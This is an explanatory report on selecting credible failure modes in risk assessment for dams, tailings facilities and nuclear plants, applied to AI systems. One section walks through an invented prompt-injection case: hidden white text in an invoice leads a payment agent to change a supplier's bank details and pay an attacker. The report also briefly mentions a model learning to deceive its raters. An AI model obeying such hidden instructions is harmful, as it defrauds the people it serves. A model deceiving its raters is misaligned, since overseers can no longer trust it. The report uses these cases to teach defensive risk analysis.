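# Selecting credible failure modes and initiating events in risk assessment of AI systems

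## What a credible failure mode is

A credible failure mode is a way a system could fail that its safety reviewers judge plausible enough to analyse and plan for. Engineers use the term for dams and for tailings facilities, which store the rock or soil left over after a mine separates out the valuable part. Other hazardous industries make a similar selection, and researchers have begun to adapt the underlying methods to artificial intelligence (AI).

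### Why a review has to select

People can imagine far more failures than anyone can study. Blackett's *Identifying, Describing, and Classifying Potential Failure Modes*, a training course for engineers who review US hydropower dams, asks teams to think of every way their dam can fail, and says the list of things to consider is almost never ending. Describing the candidates properly can take a team up to a week for one dam, and quantitative risk analysis adds more time and expense. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US federal agency that runs many of the large dams in the western states, gives this in *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019) as a reason to screen failure modes first and quantify only those that could matter.

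Screening affects more than spending on analysis. The Bureau also uses it to find where a dam needs better monitoring, more data or an interim repair. Blackett's model wording for a rejected failure mode excludes it from both the risk analysis and the monitoring programme. Emergency planning also depends on which failure modes are judged credible. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of mining companies, recommends in its *Good practice guide* (2021) for tailings facilities that operators write emergency plans for the credible failure modes that could lead to an emergency. Where tailings could flow out and do damage, the operator should also calculate which land the flow would cover, how deep it would be and how soon it would reach each community. A village below a mine therefore gets a flood map and a warning system only if somebody has judged a flow failure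 credible.

Dropping a real failure mode is a worse mistake than keeping an implausible one, which only wastes some analysis. The operator may be left without a risk estimate, instruments or an evacuation plan for the dropped failure mode, and later work is unlikely to reveal the omission. The Bureau therefore wants detailed written reasons for every exclusion.

### The parts of a failure mode

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the water behind a dam, which can sit there for a century without hurting anyone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI model's capabilities as hazards, so a test score that measures a capability does not by itself give the likelihood or size of any harm.

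A failure mechanism is the process by which a system fails. In an earth dam, for example, seeping water can carry soil out with it until a channel opens. An initiating event, such as a flood, an earthquake, a gate malfunction or an operator's mistake, starts a failure sequence. It happens at a particular time, unlike a hazard, which is present all along. The two are easy to confuse, and Touzet and colleagues treat them as the same in passing when they trace a scenario from "a single hazard (or initiating event)".

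The progression is the series of steps from the initiating event to the harm, including each point at which a safeguard works or fails. A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent the sequence, stop it or limit its harm; ICMM calls safeguards risk controls. ICMM's example of a broken tailings pipeline shows why the description should include safeguards. The break may spill very little if the pressure sensors and automatic shut-off valves work, but it can end in catastrophe if they fail at a remote site with few inspections.

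The term failure mode has two uses. Dam engineers use it for what Blackett calls "a specific chain of events leading to a dam failure", where failure means any uncontrolled release of water, not only a collapse. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method that goes through a system part by part, a failure mode is the way one part fails, and the analyst then lists its causes and effects. A switch that does not stop a motor is a complete failure mode in this second sense, but a dam engineer would call it one step in a failure mode. Touzet and colleagues apply the second sense to an AI system. The part is the training procedure meant to make the model behave as its developers want, the failure mode is that the model learns to deceive the people who rate its answers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody requested. Such an entry leaves out the event that would set off the harm and the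 steps by which the harm would reach anyone. From here on, failure mode means the whole chain of events.

### The three-part test

ICMM defines a credible failure mode as "credible mechanism + credible initiating event + credible failure process", and the failure mode is credible only if all three elements are. The "failure process" corresponds to progression in this report. A credible failure mode with credible consequences is what ICMM calls a credible failure scenario, which an emergency plan has to address. The formula comes from the 2021 edition of ICMM's guidance. A mining.com report, *ICMM releases updated tailings management and mine closure guidance*, announced a second edition.

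The formula's weakness is that "credible" appears on both sides, so it divides the judgement into three without giving a standard for any of them. Just before the formula, ICMM supplies a standard by describing credible failure modes as failure mechanisms that are technically feasible given the facility's materials, shape, drainage and the loads it may have to bear. The glossary repeats this description but omits the loads, the only part that related to an initiating event, so its definition tests only the mechanism. How much likelihood, if any, "credible" should imply is still disputed. *Credible Failure Modes*, by Small, Küpper and colleagues, summarises two workshops that tailings specialists held on how to interpret the word.

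The Bureau of Reclamation divides the chain a little differently, into the initiator, the failure progression and the resulting impacts. The progression includes the mechanism, and the impacts cover the size and speed of the breach. Keeping the mechanism separate, as ICMM does, helps with screening, because any of the three elements can make a failure mode not credible, for quite different reasons.

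Suppose a strong earthquake shakes a tailings facility above a town, but the tailings hold too little water to flow. A mudflow through the town is then not a credible failure mode, because it has an initiating event but no mechanism. The operator may still have to plan for a slump, a different failure mode that would not reach as far.

Blackett describes a failure mode with a sound mechanism but no credible initiating event. A storm sends 100,000 cubic feet of water per second (about 2,800 cubic metres) into a reservoir while the spillway gates are frozen shut. The water rises, pours over the embankment and erodes it until the dam breaches. But an inflow of that size needs warm rain high in the basin, and the weather records contain no case of such rain coinciding with freezing temperatures at the dam. Blackett's example team calls the combination so remote as to be non-credible.

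The progression to failure can also stop partway. Floods happen and flowing water erodes embankments, but the water would not reach the crest at a facility with confirmed room for several of the largest inflows that engineers consider possible. ICMM would typically not count overtopping as credible there, provided that analysis has shown the stored water would not destabilise the structure.

In each case, the failure mode would become credible if the missing part appeared. Wetter tailings would supply the mechanism, a change in winter weather would supply the initiating event, and the loss of the pond's spare capacity would allow the failure to progress. ICMM asks operators to repeat the assessment throughout the life of the facility, especially after material changes. If a team records only "not credible", the next team can't check whether the reason still holds.

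### A gate failure, before and after

The Bureau of Reclamation's chapter gives several failure mode descriptions in two versions, a first draft with too little detail and an edited one. One draft reads, in full, "Dam overtopping due to gate failure". Most readers would probably picture a gate that jams shut while the reservoir fills.

The edited version describes almost the reverse. The dam has four spillway gates, but only one is automated. In a large flood, the operators need to release more water than that gate can safely pass. The gate's limit switch, which should keep it from opening too far, fails because the remote-control system has lost communications, as happened in 1994. The gate opens fully, and the water destroys the main access road. An operator sets out for the dam but cannot reach the gate controls in time. One gate is not enough for the flood, so water flows over the top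 of the dam and erodes it down to the level of the stream. Blackett's version of the case adds that the spillway has to pass 9,000 cubic feet per second (about 255 cubic metres per second), and that the limit switch was there to protect the road, the only one to the dam.

In the terms defined above, the hazard is the stored water, the initiating event is the flood, and the mechanism is erosion by water running over the embankment. The progression is everything from the failed switch to the late operator. The dam has three more gates in reserve, but people have to open them on site, and water from the first gate can wash away the road they need to get there. Inspecting the gates one by one would not reveal this problem. Reviewers working from the first draft might have spent money on stronger gate motors. The full chain points to other remedies: a second communications link, remote control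 for another gate, or an operator at the dam before a forecast flood arrives.

The Bureau of Reclamation gives three reasons for insisting on this much detail. Team members need to be discussing the same failure, anyone reading the report years later needs to understand what the team meant, and analysts need the separate steps to estimate the risk.

### The same form for an AI agent

The same form can be used for AI systems. In an invented example, a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, reads each invoice, compares the bank account on it with the company's supplier register, and orders the payment. A person approves anything above 10,000 dollars. The equivalent of the Bureau's first draft would be "agent makes a fraudulent payment".

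The following is an example of a usable description. An attacker emails an invoice for 8,000 dollars in the name of a regular supplier. The invoice contains an instruction to update the supplier's bank details before paying, written in white text on a white background so that software reads it but a person does not see it. The agent receives the company's instructions and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text, and acts on the hidden line as if the company had written it. It enters the attacker's account in the register. The account check then compares the invoice with the altered register and finds a match. Because the sum is below the approval limit, no person reviews the payment, and the bank transfers the money. The company discovers the fraud when the supplier's next genuine invoice fails the same check.

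The mechanism is that the agent obeys instructions hidden in documents, a weakness that security researchers call prompt injection. The initiating event is the arrival of the malicious invoice. The progression is the series of checks that fail to stop the payment. Among these, the account check resembles the washed-out road. A reviewer who listed the safeguards separately would have counted it as protection, but the agent is allowed to edit the register, so an earlier step can disable the check.

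The three-part test applies here as it does to a dam. This failure mode would have no mechanism if separate software extracted only the amount, the date and the account number, and the agent never saw free text. It would have no initiating event if no outsider could get a document to the agent. Its progression would stop if an employee had to phone the supplier before any change of bank details, provided the employee actually made the call.

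Unlike the flood, the initiating event here is a deliberate act by someone who wants the harm, and this difference matters for later steps. Touzet and colleagues call the branch of risk modelling that deals with such adversaries "threat modelling". They warn that repeated attacks are not independent trials, since an attacker learns from failed attempts.

### Event trees, fault trees and three questions about risk

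An event tree is a diagram that runs forward from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard works or fails. For the gate failure, the analyst starts with the flood and asks whether the limit switch holds, then whether the operator arrives in time. The probability of one path is the product of the probabilities along it:

P(breach by this path) = P(flood) × P(switch fails, given the flood) × P(operator too late, given the flood and the failed switch)

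With invented figures of 1 in 100 a year for the flood, 1 in 10 for the switch and 1 in 2 for the operator, the result is 1 in 2,000 a year. This result depends heavily on the conditions stated after "given". On an ordinary day, with the road intact, the operator might be too late only 1 time in 50. An analyst who used that figure would get 1 in 50,000 a year and understate the danger by a factor of 25. The full description prevents this error because it puts the loss of the road before the operator's journey.

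A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The analyst joins the causes with AND where all of them have to occur and with OR where any one is enough. For example, the unwanted event "the company pays a fraudster" requires a false account number in the register AND no telephone call to the supplier. The false number could come from an agent that followed a hidden instruction, OR a clerk who believed a forged letter, OR an intruder in the database. An event tree that began with the malicious invoice would not have included the clerk. The smallest combinations of causes that suffice for the unwanted event are called minimal cut sets. This tree has three, and all of them include the missing telephone call, so money spent on ensuring that the call is made would reduce the risk from all three. Analysts often use the two diagrams together,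 with the event tree setting out the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard giving the probability that it fails.

Both diagrams support the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* defines risk as a "set of triplets", each of which answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The set is written {(S₁, L₁, X₁), (S₂, L₂, X₂), …}, where S is a scenario, L is its likelihood and X is its consequences. A fully described failure mode answers the first question. Screening therefore shortens the list of scenarios before anyone has worked out the other two answers in detail. When a team drops a scenario, its whole triplet is removed from the set, which lowers the calculated risk even though the dam has not changed. Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition to include completeness, the degree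 to which the list covers the ways the system can actually fail.

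## How a review team finds and describes candidate failures

A team has to identify possible failure modes before it can judge which are credible. Dam engineers do this in a potential failure mode analysis, where people who know the dam meet for several days to work out how it could fail. Nuclear engineers start a probabilistic risk assessment by compiling a list of initiating events.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US hydropower dams not owned by the federal government, sets out the dam procedure in detail in Chapter 17 of its *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021). The chapter defines failure more broadly than Blackett's uncontrolled release of water. It also counts a gate or pump that does not do its job, if harm follows. Its example is the 2017 spillway failure at Oroville Dam in California, which threatened the project's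 safety and operation although the dam itself did not breach.

### Records, the site and the operators

The owner appoints a team leader to gather the documents and arrange the meetings. The facilitator, an engineer with at least ten years' experience with dams, runs the discussion. FERC does not let owners or their staff facilitate reviews of their own dams. The facilitator asks questions but has no say in which failure modes the team keeps. A core team of engineers and other specialists normally makes that decision. FERC staff also attend. They object when the core team has not justified a decision, but their silence does not mean they approve.

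A review team is expected to collect all of a dam's records, including design reports, construction photographs, soil borings, flood and earthquake studies, incident reports, and monitoring data for the whole life of the dam. The Bureau of Reclamation wants more than one qualified person to read them, because one reader may notice what another misses. Sometimes the only evidence of old sinkholes and leaks is in the archives. According to FERC, the search typically turns up information that most people now working on the dam's safety did not know.

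The team then visits the dam and talks to the people who operate it. Operators know where practice differs from the written procedures, and they must be able to say so without fear of punishment by their managers. In FERC's account of "Dam A", a consulting firm had calculated that the dam could pass a sizeable part of the largest flood that engineers consider possible, using its main gates and emergency spillways. At the site, the reviewers found that arch rings blocked the emergency spillway bays, and somebody would have to blast them away with dynamite. The owner thought the blasting highly improbable, since a sizeable town lay a mile or so downstream. The holes for the dynamite would also probably be under water by the time anyone decided to use them, and nobody had written a plan for the blasting.

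Dam A's drawings also described a "fuse plug", a section meant to give way in a flood, but a bulldozer would have had to dig it out first. The operators did not know where it began and ended, and they had no equipment to dig it out. The design had the concrete structures overtopping first, but survey data showed that the lowest point of the project was now an earth dam on the reservoir's edge. The firm had used standard methods and the spillway capacities that the owner supplied, but its calculation was of little use because much of that capacity would probably have been unavailable in a real flood.

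### Brainstorming the candidates

The meeting opens with a presentation on the dam's design, construction and performance, which can take several hours for a large project. The team then tries to name every way the dam could fail, and nobody criticises a suggestion until the team has finished suggesting ideas. FERC also forbids using lists from earlier reviews at this stage, so that people think about the dam afresh. The team checks the old lists afterwards for anything it missed.

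The facilitator keeps the search methodical by taking the team through the project one component and one load at a time. For an earth dam, the team might start with erosion inside the embankment at the normal reservoir level, then consider erosion through the foundation, and later repeat the process for floods, earthquakes and ice. The team can identify more than a hundred candidate failures for a large project.

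FERC excludes terrorism and attacks on physical or computer security from the analysis, although it says the process may help an owner assess vulnerability to terrorism. Anyone who uses the procedure for a system that people attack on purpose, such as the payment agent described earlier, has to add the attackers, because a search through components and natural loads would not identify them.

### From a line on a flip chart to a full description

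The team first records each candidate as a short note, with just enough detail to distinguish it from similar candidates. When the team expands the note into a full chain of events, FERC asks it to assume that every step is certain to happen. The team discusses likelihood only once the chain is complete. Without this rule, people tend to argue about the probability of an early step and may never work out how the chain would have ended.

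The chain can often continue in several ways, just as seeping water can take many paths through an embankment. The team follows the most likely path and notes the others on a separate list, sometimes called a "parking lot", because each may be its own failure mode. FERC warns against lumping the paths together, because people who discuss several at once lose track of which one they mean. A drawing of each path helps everyone discuss the same one. Two failure modes generally need separate descriptions if they differ in path or initiating event, or differ substantially in likelihood, consequences, monitoring or remedies.

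Bureau of Reclamation teams first set aside the candidates that they do not expect to add much to the risk, and then describe the rest in full. FERC also permits early screening once the team has enough information to justify it. Screening early saves a good deal of time, but the team may reject a candidate based on a note as short as "Dam overtopping due to gate failure".

### Two lists of factors

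Once the team has described a failure mode, it lists the facts that make it more likely and those that make it less likely. The Bureau of Reclamation illustrates this with erosion inside an earth dam. The dam has a core of compacted soil that holds back the water, a transition zone of gravel next to it, and a shell of rockfill outside. In the failure mode, seeping water carries soil from the core through the gravel and rockfill. The erosion works back towards the reservoir until it opens a channel, or "pipe", through the core. The pipe grows, the crest collapses into it, and the dam breaches.

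The factors that make this failure more likely are:

- The gravel does not meet modern standards for a filter that would keep the core's soil in place.
- The gravel may lose its own finer grains, which would make it a still worse filter.
- The reservoir has never filled to its planned upper level, although it has come within 9 feet (2.7 metres). Snowmelt of a size expected once in 50 to 100 years might fill it, and most dam failures happen at water levels that a reservoir reaches for the first time.
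- The soil of the core is firm enough to form a roof over a pipe, so the pipe could stay open.
- Instruments from the original construction, since abandoned, showed a pressure difference that drives water from the core into the gravel.

The factors that make it less likely are:

- Very little water seeps out. A measuring weir at the foot of the dam records about 10 gallons (38 litres) a minute when the reservoir is high and no rain has fallen, which is unlikely to start erosion.
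- The core is well compacted and its soil has some plasticity, so it does not erode easily.
- The team knows of no steps in the excavated ground under the dam that could crack the core.
- If erosion does start, the gravel may clog and stop it before the dam breaches.

The firmness of the core appears on both lists because compacted, slightly plastic soil makes it harder for erosion to begin but also keeps the pipe open once erosion is under way. A team that recorded only "good core material" would lose this distinction. FERC's form preserves it by giving each stage of the failure, from the initial flaw to the breach, its own rows for factors.

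During the meeting, the note-taker may write only "very little seepage is seen downstream". The final report must also give the weir reading and the conditions at the time, and explain why such a small flow is reassuring.

The team next considers the consequences, but only roughly at this stage. In the Bureau of Reclamation's example, a breach would threaten about 90 people, several farmhouses, an interstate highway, a railway line and a town about 30 miles (48 kilometres) downstream. The rockfill would hide any seepage, and rain often masks the true flow at the weir. The erosion could be far advanced by the time anyone noticed it, and the reservoir could empty less than an hour after the pipe reached it. A low reading at the weir, the most reassuring of the factors, is good evidence only in dry weather and only if the seepage reaches the weir.

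### What happens to each candidate

FERC has the team ask four questions about each candidate, in a fixed order. Is it physically possible? Would it lead to a failure in the wider sense? Is it too remote to be a safety concern? Is it already in progress or imminent? The answers lead to one of seven outcomes.

| Outcome | When the team chooses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The failure mode is impossible or would not amount to a failure | The team records its reasons |
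| Clearly negligible | It is possible but extremely remote | The team records its reasons, and later reviews reconsider it |
| Insufficient information | The team cannot place it elsewhere, even on limited evidence | The team identifies studies that could settle the question |
| Asset management | It would only cost the owner money, below a threshold the owner sets | FERC encourages the owner to consider action |
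| Financial/damage state | It would only cost the owner money, above that threshold | The team treats it like a credible failure mode |
| Credible | It passes the tests above and is neither under way nor imminent | The team considers monitoring, emergency plans and ways to reduce the risk |
| Urgent | It is in progress or imminent | The owner contacts FERC within seven days to discuss a plan |

The owner's financial threshold cannot exceed $10 million. FERC defines the boundary between credible and clearly negligible failure modes with both a numerical cut-off and a description in words.

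"Insufficient information" is meant as a last resort. This stops a team from using it for every difficult candidate, but it also pushes a team with little evidence to pick another outcome. The table of results doesn't show whether a decision rests on a thorough investigation or a guess, so the written justification has to make that clear. FERC also requires the report to record whether the team agreed and, if not, to describe the differences and the reasons for them.

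FERC's worked example, Notur Dam, starts with 50 candidates. The results table lists 27 as credible, 15 as clearly negligible, 5 as financial/damage state, 3 as ruled out and none in the other three groups. Five of the credible failure modes, which a calculation of the dam's strength would not have found, are floods in which the spillway cannot release enough water because the gates stick, debris blocks them, the power fails, communications fail or too few staff are available.

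The same mechanism can be credible under one load and clearly negligible under another. A leak along the left spillway wall is clearly negligible at the ordinary reservoir level but credible in a flood. Erosion of the core into gaps in the foundation gravel is credible at the ordinary level but clearly negligible in a flood. There may be a good reason for the erosion's lower rating in a flood, such as the flood's short duration, but the table does not give one.

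A second table in the example, which assigns inspections, monitoring and remedies to the credible failure modes, has only 26 entries. It omits, apparently by mistake, an earthquake that deforms the embankment until water runs over the top. At a real dam, an omission like this could leave a credible failure mode without any planned monitoring, even though the team had identified it and judged it correctly.

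### How nuclear analysts list initiating events

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, has issued several guides to this work. In the IAEA's *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), an initiating event is one that disturbs the plant and could lead to damage to the reactor core, depending on whether the safeguards work. If an event is missing from the list, the calculated frequency of core damage will be too low by

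f(event) × P(safety systems fail, given the event)

If the event happens once in 20 years and the safety systems fail 1 time in 50,000 (both figures are invented), the chance of a shortfall is one in a million a year. A much rarer event could matter more if it also disabled the systems that should respond to it. For example, losing a plant's cooling water supply can both disturb the reactor and stop the emergency equipment that depends on the same water. The IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) singles out failures of this kind as particularly important. The spillway gate whose opening washes out the road to the other gates is a similar case.

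One way to find initiating events is to reason backwards from the unwanted outcome. Analysts do this with a master logic diagram, which *A review for identification of initiating events in event tree development process* (2014) describes as a special type of fault tree. For a nuclear plant, they put core damage at the top and ask what could cause it, then ask the same question about each cause. The core could overheat because it produces too much heat or gets too little cooling. Cooling could fall because coolant escapes, because it flows too slowly or because the plant no longer carries the heat away. The flow could slow because a pump stops or seizes, or because its shaft breaks. These pump failures are specific enough to list as initiating events.

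The IAEA divides transients, which are disturbances other than a loss of coolant, in much the same way. Its categories include increased or decreased heat removal, reduced coolant flow, abnormal reactor power and too much coolant. The final category covers any other event that shuts the reactor down. This makes the list formally complete, but analysts still have to think of the specific events that belong in that category.

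Analysts check their reasoning against operating experience. Their list has to include every initiating event that has occurred at the plant, and they also search the records of similar plants. In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events Coding Guidance* uses plant operators' event reports to estimate how often such events occur, and compares the results with the figures in risk assessments. Analysts then compare their list with the lists for similar plants. If the lists differ, the IAEA expects them to add any missing event or explain why it does not apply. Its 1993 guide supports this comparison with a database of about 300 records from some 30 plant assessments.

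The resulting list is usually too long to analyse event by event, so analysts group similar events. Events in a group should be the same, or very similar, in how the accident would develop, what the plant's safety systems would have to achieve, how the event would affect those systems, and what the operators would have to do. Analysts then apply the strictest requirement of any event in the group to the whole group. For example, they group breaks in coolant pipes by size, because size largely determines which pumps can replace the lost water. They treat a burst steam generator tube separately, even if the leak is small, because the coolant can escape from the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

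### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced initiating events and event trees in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to the IAEA's 1993 guide. The study covered the two main types of US reactor, using 23 categories of transient and 6 of coolant loss for pressurised-water reactors, and 20 and 4 respectively for boiling-water reactors. It divided pipe breaks into three sizes, the smallest from half an inch to 2 inches (1.2 to 5.1 centimetres) across. It then grouped almost all the transients that engineers expected to occur and modelled them together.

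Operating records soon lengthened the list. In 1978 the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body of the US power industry, compiled 1,459 transients from 42 reactors. It sorted them into 41 categories for pressurised-water reactors and 37 for boiling-water reactors, nearly twice as many as the Reactor Safety Study had used. A later update contained 5,406 events but kept the same categories. This suggests, though not strongly, that the list of common transients was close to complete by 1978. People who sort new reports into existing categories may not notice when they need another one. The update also covered only 674 reactor-years, far too few to reveal an event that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years.

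The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, started with one of the common transients, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant, and about half the core melted.

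Analysts could have listed the loss of the feedwater pumps as an initiating event and still not foreseen what followed. The stuck valve turned a transient into a small leak, and the operators then disabled a safeguard that was working. Before the accident, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest coolant pipe because they assumed that a plant able to survive this could survive anything smaller. But a large break develops so fast that automatic systems have to handle it, while a small leak leaves time for operators to intervene, and they may do the wrong thing.

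The danger of small leaks was known before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and transients contributed more to the risk than the largest pipe break. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there cut back the emergency pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did, but they recognised the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was not harmed. Nobody passed an effective warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island, and neither the study nor the Davis-Besse event had changed what they were trained to do.

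Current guidance gives these sequences more attention. The IAEA tells analysts to include valve failures, "in particular relief valves", among the possible causes of coolant loss. It also considers it good practice to diagram the sequence of events, including the operators' actions, before building the event tree.

### Starting from the structure or from the list

Dam reviewers start from the weaknesses of one structure, while nuclear analysts start from a general list of disturbances and adapt it to the plant. Each approach suits its industry, because reactors of the same type share many systems, so a fault at one plant is evidence about the others. How a dam can fail depends much more on its own ground, construction and history. The reviewers of Dam A could not have learned from a general list that the dynamite holes would be under water. But a general list can help a team consider an event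 that none of its members has experienced.

Each industry also borrows from the other's approach. Dam teams consult general lists after brainstorming, and nuclear analysts study the design and layout of the individual plant. FERC acknowledges that a single chain of events, the usual form in US dam reviews, can miss dependencies between parts of a system. For complicated combinations of machinery, electrical systems and people, it also recommends fault trees and part-by-part analysis.

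The two industries also group their results differently. Nuclear analysts combine events that need the same response from the safety systems, because they want to calculate how often those systems would fail to protect the core. Dam reviewers list each failure path separately, even when they all end in the same breach, because the owner has to know where to look for the first signs of trouble.

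## Striking out failures as impossible or too rare

FERC lets a dam team rule out a failure that is physically possible but extremely remote, such as a slide that only a once-in-ten-million-years earthquake could cause. Tailings engineers disagree about whether remoteness is a good enough reason to rule out a failure.

A group of industry leaders held two workshops on the question in November 2021 and April 2023. Small and colleagues report two interpretations in use. Under one, a failure mode is credible if it is physically possible. Under the other, a team may also drop a failure mode that is possible but negligible, as long as it defines "negligible" clearly. Supporters of both want a thorough risk assessment, and workshop participants concluded that both interpretations satisfy the intent of the industry's global standard.

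An impossible failure has a frequency of zero, so a team that estimates frequencies correctly and drops failures that are too rare will also drop all the impossible ones. The dispute is therefore only about failures that are possible but very rare.

### Keeping every failure that is physically possible

The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020) came from the Global Tailings Review, which ICMM convened with the United Nations Environment Programme and a network of investors. The standard's glossary defines credible failure modes as "technically feasible failure mechanisms", given the materials in the structure and its foundation, the shape of the structure, its drainage and the control of surface water. ICMM's description, given earlier, is nearly the same.

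The glossary adds that the term "is not associated with a probability of this event occurring". This could mean only that a credible failure need not be likely, in which case an operator might still drop a failure for being extremely rare, or it could mean that rarity is never a reason to drop one. Other parts of the standard favour the second, stricter reading. Operators have to carry out a breach analysis, a study of where the tailings would go if the facility failed. The analysis has to use credible failure modes, and the glossary describes its scenarios as "not connected to probability of occurrence". The mining consultancy SRK, in *GISTM and why you should 'breach' your facility*, also tells operators to consider all credible failure modes, however improbable. The workshops' more permissive conclusion was about the standard's intent and came from members of the industry that has to comply,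 so an auditor who goes by the wording might not accept it.

Supporters of the physical test argue that a breach analysis is meant to help people plan an evacuation, and they need to know which houses the mud would reach and how soon. Those answers are the same whether the dam fails once in a thousand years or once in a million. If hundreds of people could die, supporters would rather have a plan they never use than depend on an estimate of how often the dam would fail.

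They also doubt that anyone can know the frequency. SRK estimates that there are 3,500 tailings dams and perhaps three or four major failures a year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per dam per year. These are consultants' round numbers, and the average includes badly run dams. Even so, an operator who drops a failure mode as rarer than 1 in a million a year is claiming a frequency a thousand times lower than the average for all major failures together. Records alone could not support that claim. If all 3,500 dams had stood for a century, they would have provided 350,000 dam-years, too few to measure a frequency of 1 in a million. Most of those dams would also differ from the operator's own in their ground, materials and construction.

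The standard sets especially cautious rules for brittle failures, in which material loses its strength suddenly and with little warning. It requires designers to guard against them with conservative criteria, "independent of trigger mechanisms". Under ICMM's three-part test, a team could call such a collapse not credible because it had found no credible initiating event. The standard rules this argument out in design, so designers have to deal with material that could collapse even if nobody can name the event that would set it off.

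The list of credible failure modes also affects how strong the facility will be. Operators classify a facility by the worst harm that a credible failure could do, and the class helps determine the size of the flood and earthquake that the design must withstand. If an operator takes a mudflow towards a town off the list because only an exceptional earthquake could cause it, the facility may fall into a lower class. Its designers may then prepare for a smaller earthquake, which makes the mudflow more likely than the operator assumed. The standard reduces this danger at new facilities by requiring operators either to design for the highest class from the start or to make sure they can upgrade to it later. The physical test avoids the problem because it keeps the mudflow on the list as long as the tailings could flow.

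The glossary states that having credible failure modes "is not a reflection of facility safety", to address a worry operators may have that a long list makes a facility look dangerous. A well-designed facility may have many credible failure modes and enough resilience against each. The test can also rule out every catastrophic failure mode, since some facilities have no credible ones.

The test depends partly on probability. Water will run over any embankment if the flood is large enough, so a team that calls overtopping physically impossible must have decided how large a flood to consider. In ICMM's example, the facility had room for several times the largest inflow that engineers consider possible. When hydrologists decide what inflow is possible, they are partly judging how rare a storm must be before they ignore it. The definition also refers to surface water control, which includes safeguards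 such as pumps and spillways, and engineers disagree about whether a team may rely on safeguards when it judges credibility.

### Dropping failures below a stated frequency

The alternative treats "not credible" as the lowest level of risk. The International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) used the term this way in workshop slides for its *Tailings Dam Safety Bulletin* (2021), which list "reduction of risk to negligible to non-credible" among the key elements of closing a facility.

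Tailings engineers have no agreed figure for that point. Willis, Gillani and Spencer, engineers at the mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto, write in *What role should controls play when declaring a failure mode non-credible?* that neither the standard nor common usage clearly defines "credible", and that many mining companies have developed their own definitions. They add that some approaches base credibility on likelihood, consequences or both. Two companies could therefore study the same facility and produce different lists of credible failure modes.

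The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives several likelihood figures in *NUREG-1520, Revision 2* (2015), which its staff use to review licence applications from fuel-cycle facilities (plants that process uranium and make reactor fuel). Each applicant proposes its own definition of "credible". The NRC acknowledged in the Federal Register (2005) that differing definitions of likelihood could make the requirements vary somewhat between plants, but its staff have to approve each definition.

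An event that is not credible needs no safeguards, so the NRC wants good reasons for the label. It accepts any one of the following:

- An external event, such as an earthquake or an aeroplane crash, has a frequency that the applicant can conservatively estimate at less than once in a million years.
- The event would take a sequence of many unlikely failures or errors, and nobody would have a reason to make those errors.
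- A convincing argument from physical laws shows that the event is impossible or extremely unlikely.

Only the criterion for external events includes a number. The criterion based on physical laws is close to the physical test that tailings engineers use. The criterion for errors is stricter than it looks, because the applicant has to consider every motive short of an intention to do harm. For example, a worker at the end of a shift might skip two separate checks for the same reason, to get home. The applicant also has to treat it as credible that untrained staff know nothing about the safe procedures. An applicant may not call a sequence not credible if it has ever occurred at any fuel-cycle facility. The NRC expects that, in most cases, only extremely unlikely external events will qualify as not credible.

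For reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, offers a scale in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). The guidance is for new designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. It sorts event sequences by their average frequency:

- Anticipated operational occurrences happen at least once in 100 plant-years, so operators should expect them during the plant's life.
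- Design basis events happen between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years.
- Beyond design basis events are rarer still, down to 5 in 10 million per plant-year.

Sequences below the lowest frequency limit stay in the results, and analysts use them to check for cliff-edge effects, where a slight change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. For example, a flood just below the top of a flood wall may do no damage, while one a few centimetres higher may submerge the emergency generators. A team that deleted the higher flood because its frequency was just below the limit would not see how close the plant was to disaster.

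US and European aviation rules require a failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Federal rules for Yucca Mountain, the proposed US repository in Nevada for spent nuclear fuel, exclude events with less than one chance in 100 million a year from the long-term safety assessment.

| Field | Figure | What happens below it |
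|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle plants, external events | 1 in 1 million a year | The event is not credible and needs no safeguards |
| Fuel-cycle plants, accidents with high consequences | 1 in 100,000 a year for each accident | The accident stays in the analysis and meets its safety target |
| Advanced reactors | 5 in 10 million per plant-year | The sequence drops out of the licensing classes but stays in the results |
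| Airliners, catastrophic failures | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | The failure stays in the analysis and meets its safety target |
| Yucca Mountain | 1 in 100 million a year | The safety assessment leaves the event out |

Of these figures, only those for external events at fuel-cycle plants and for Yucca Mountain remove an event from consideration. The aviation figure of one in a billion is a design target. The manufacturer has to analyse a catastrophic failure to show that it is rare enough, so an engineer who cited the figure as a reason not to study the failure would be misusing the rule.

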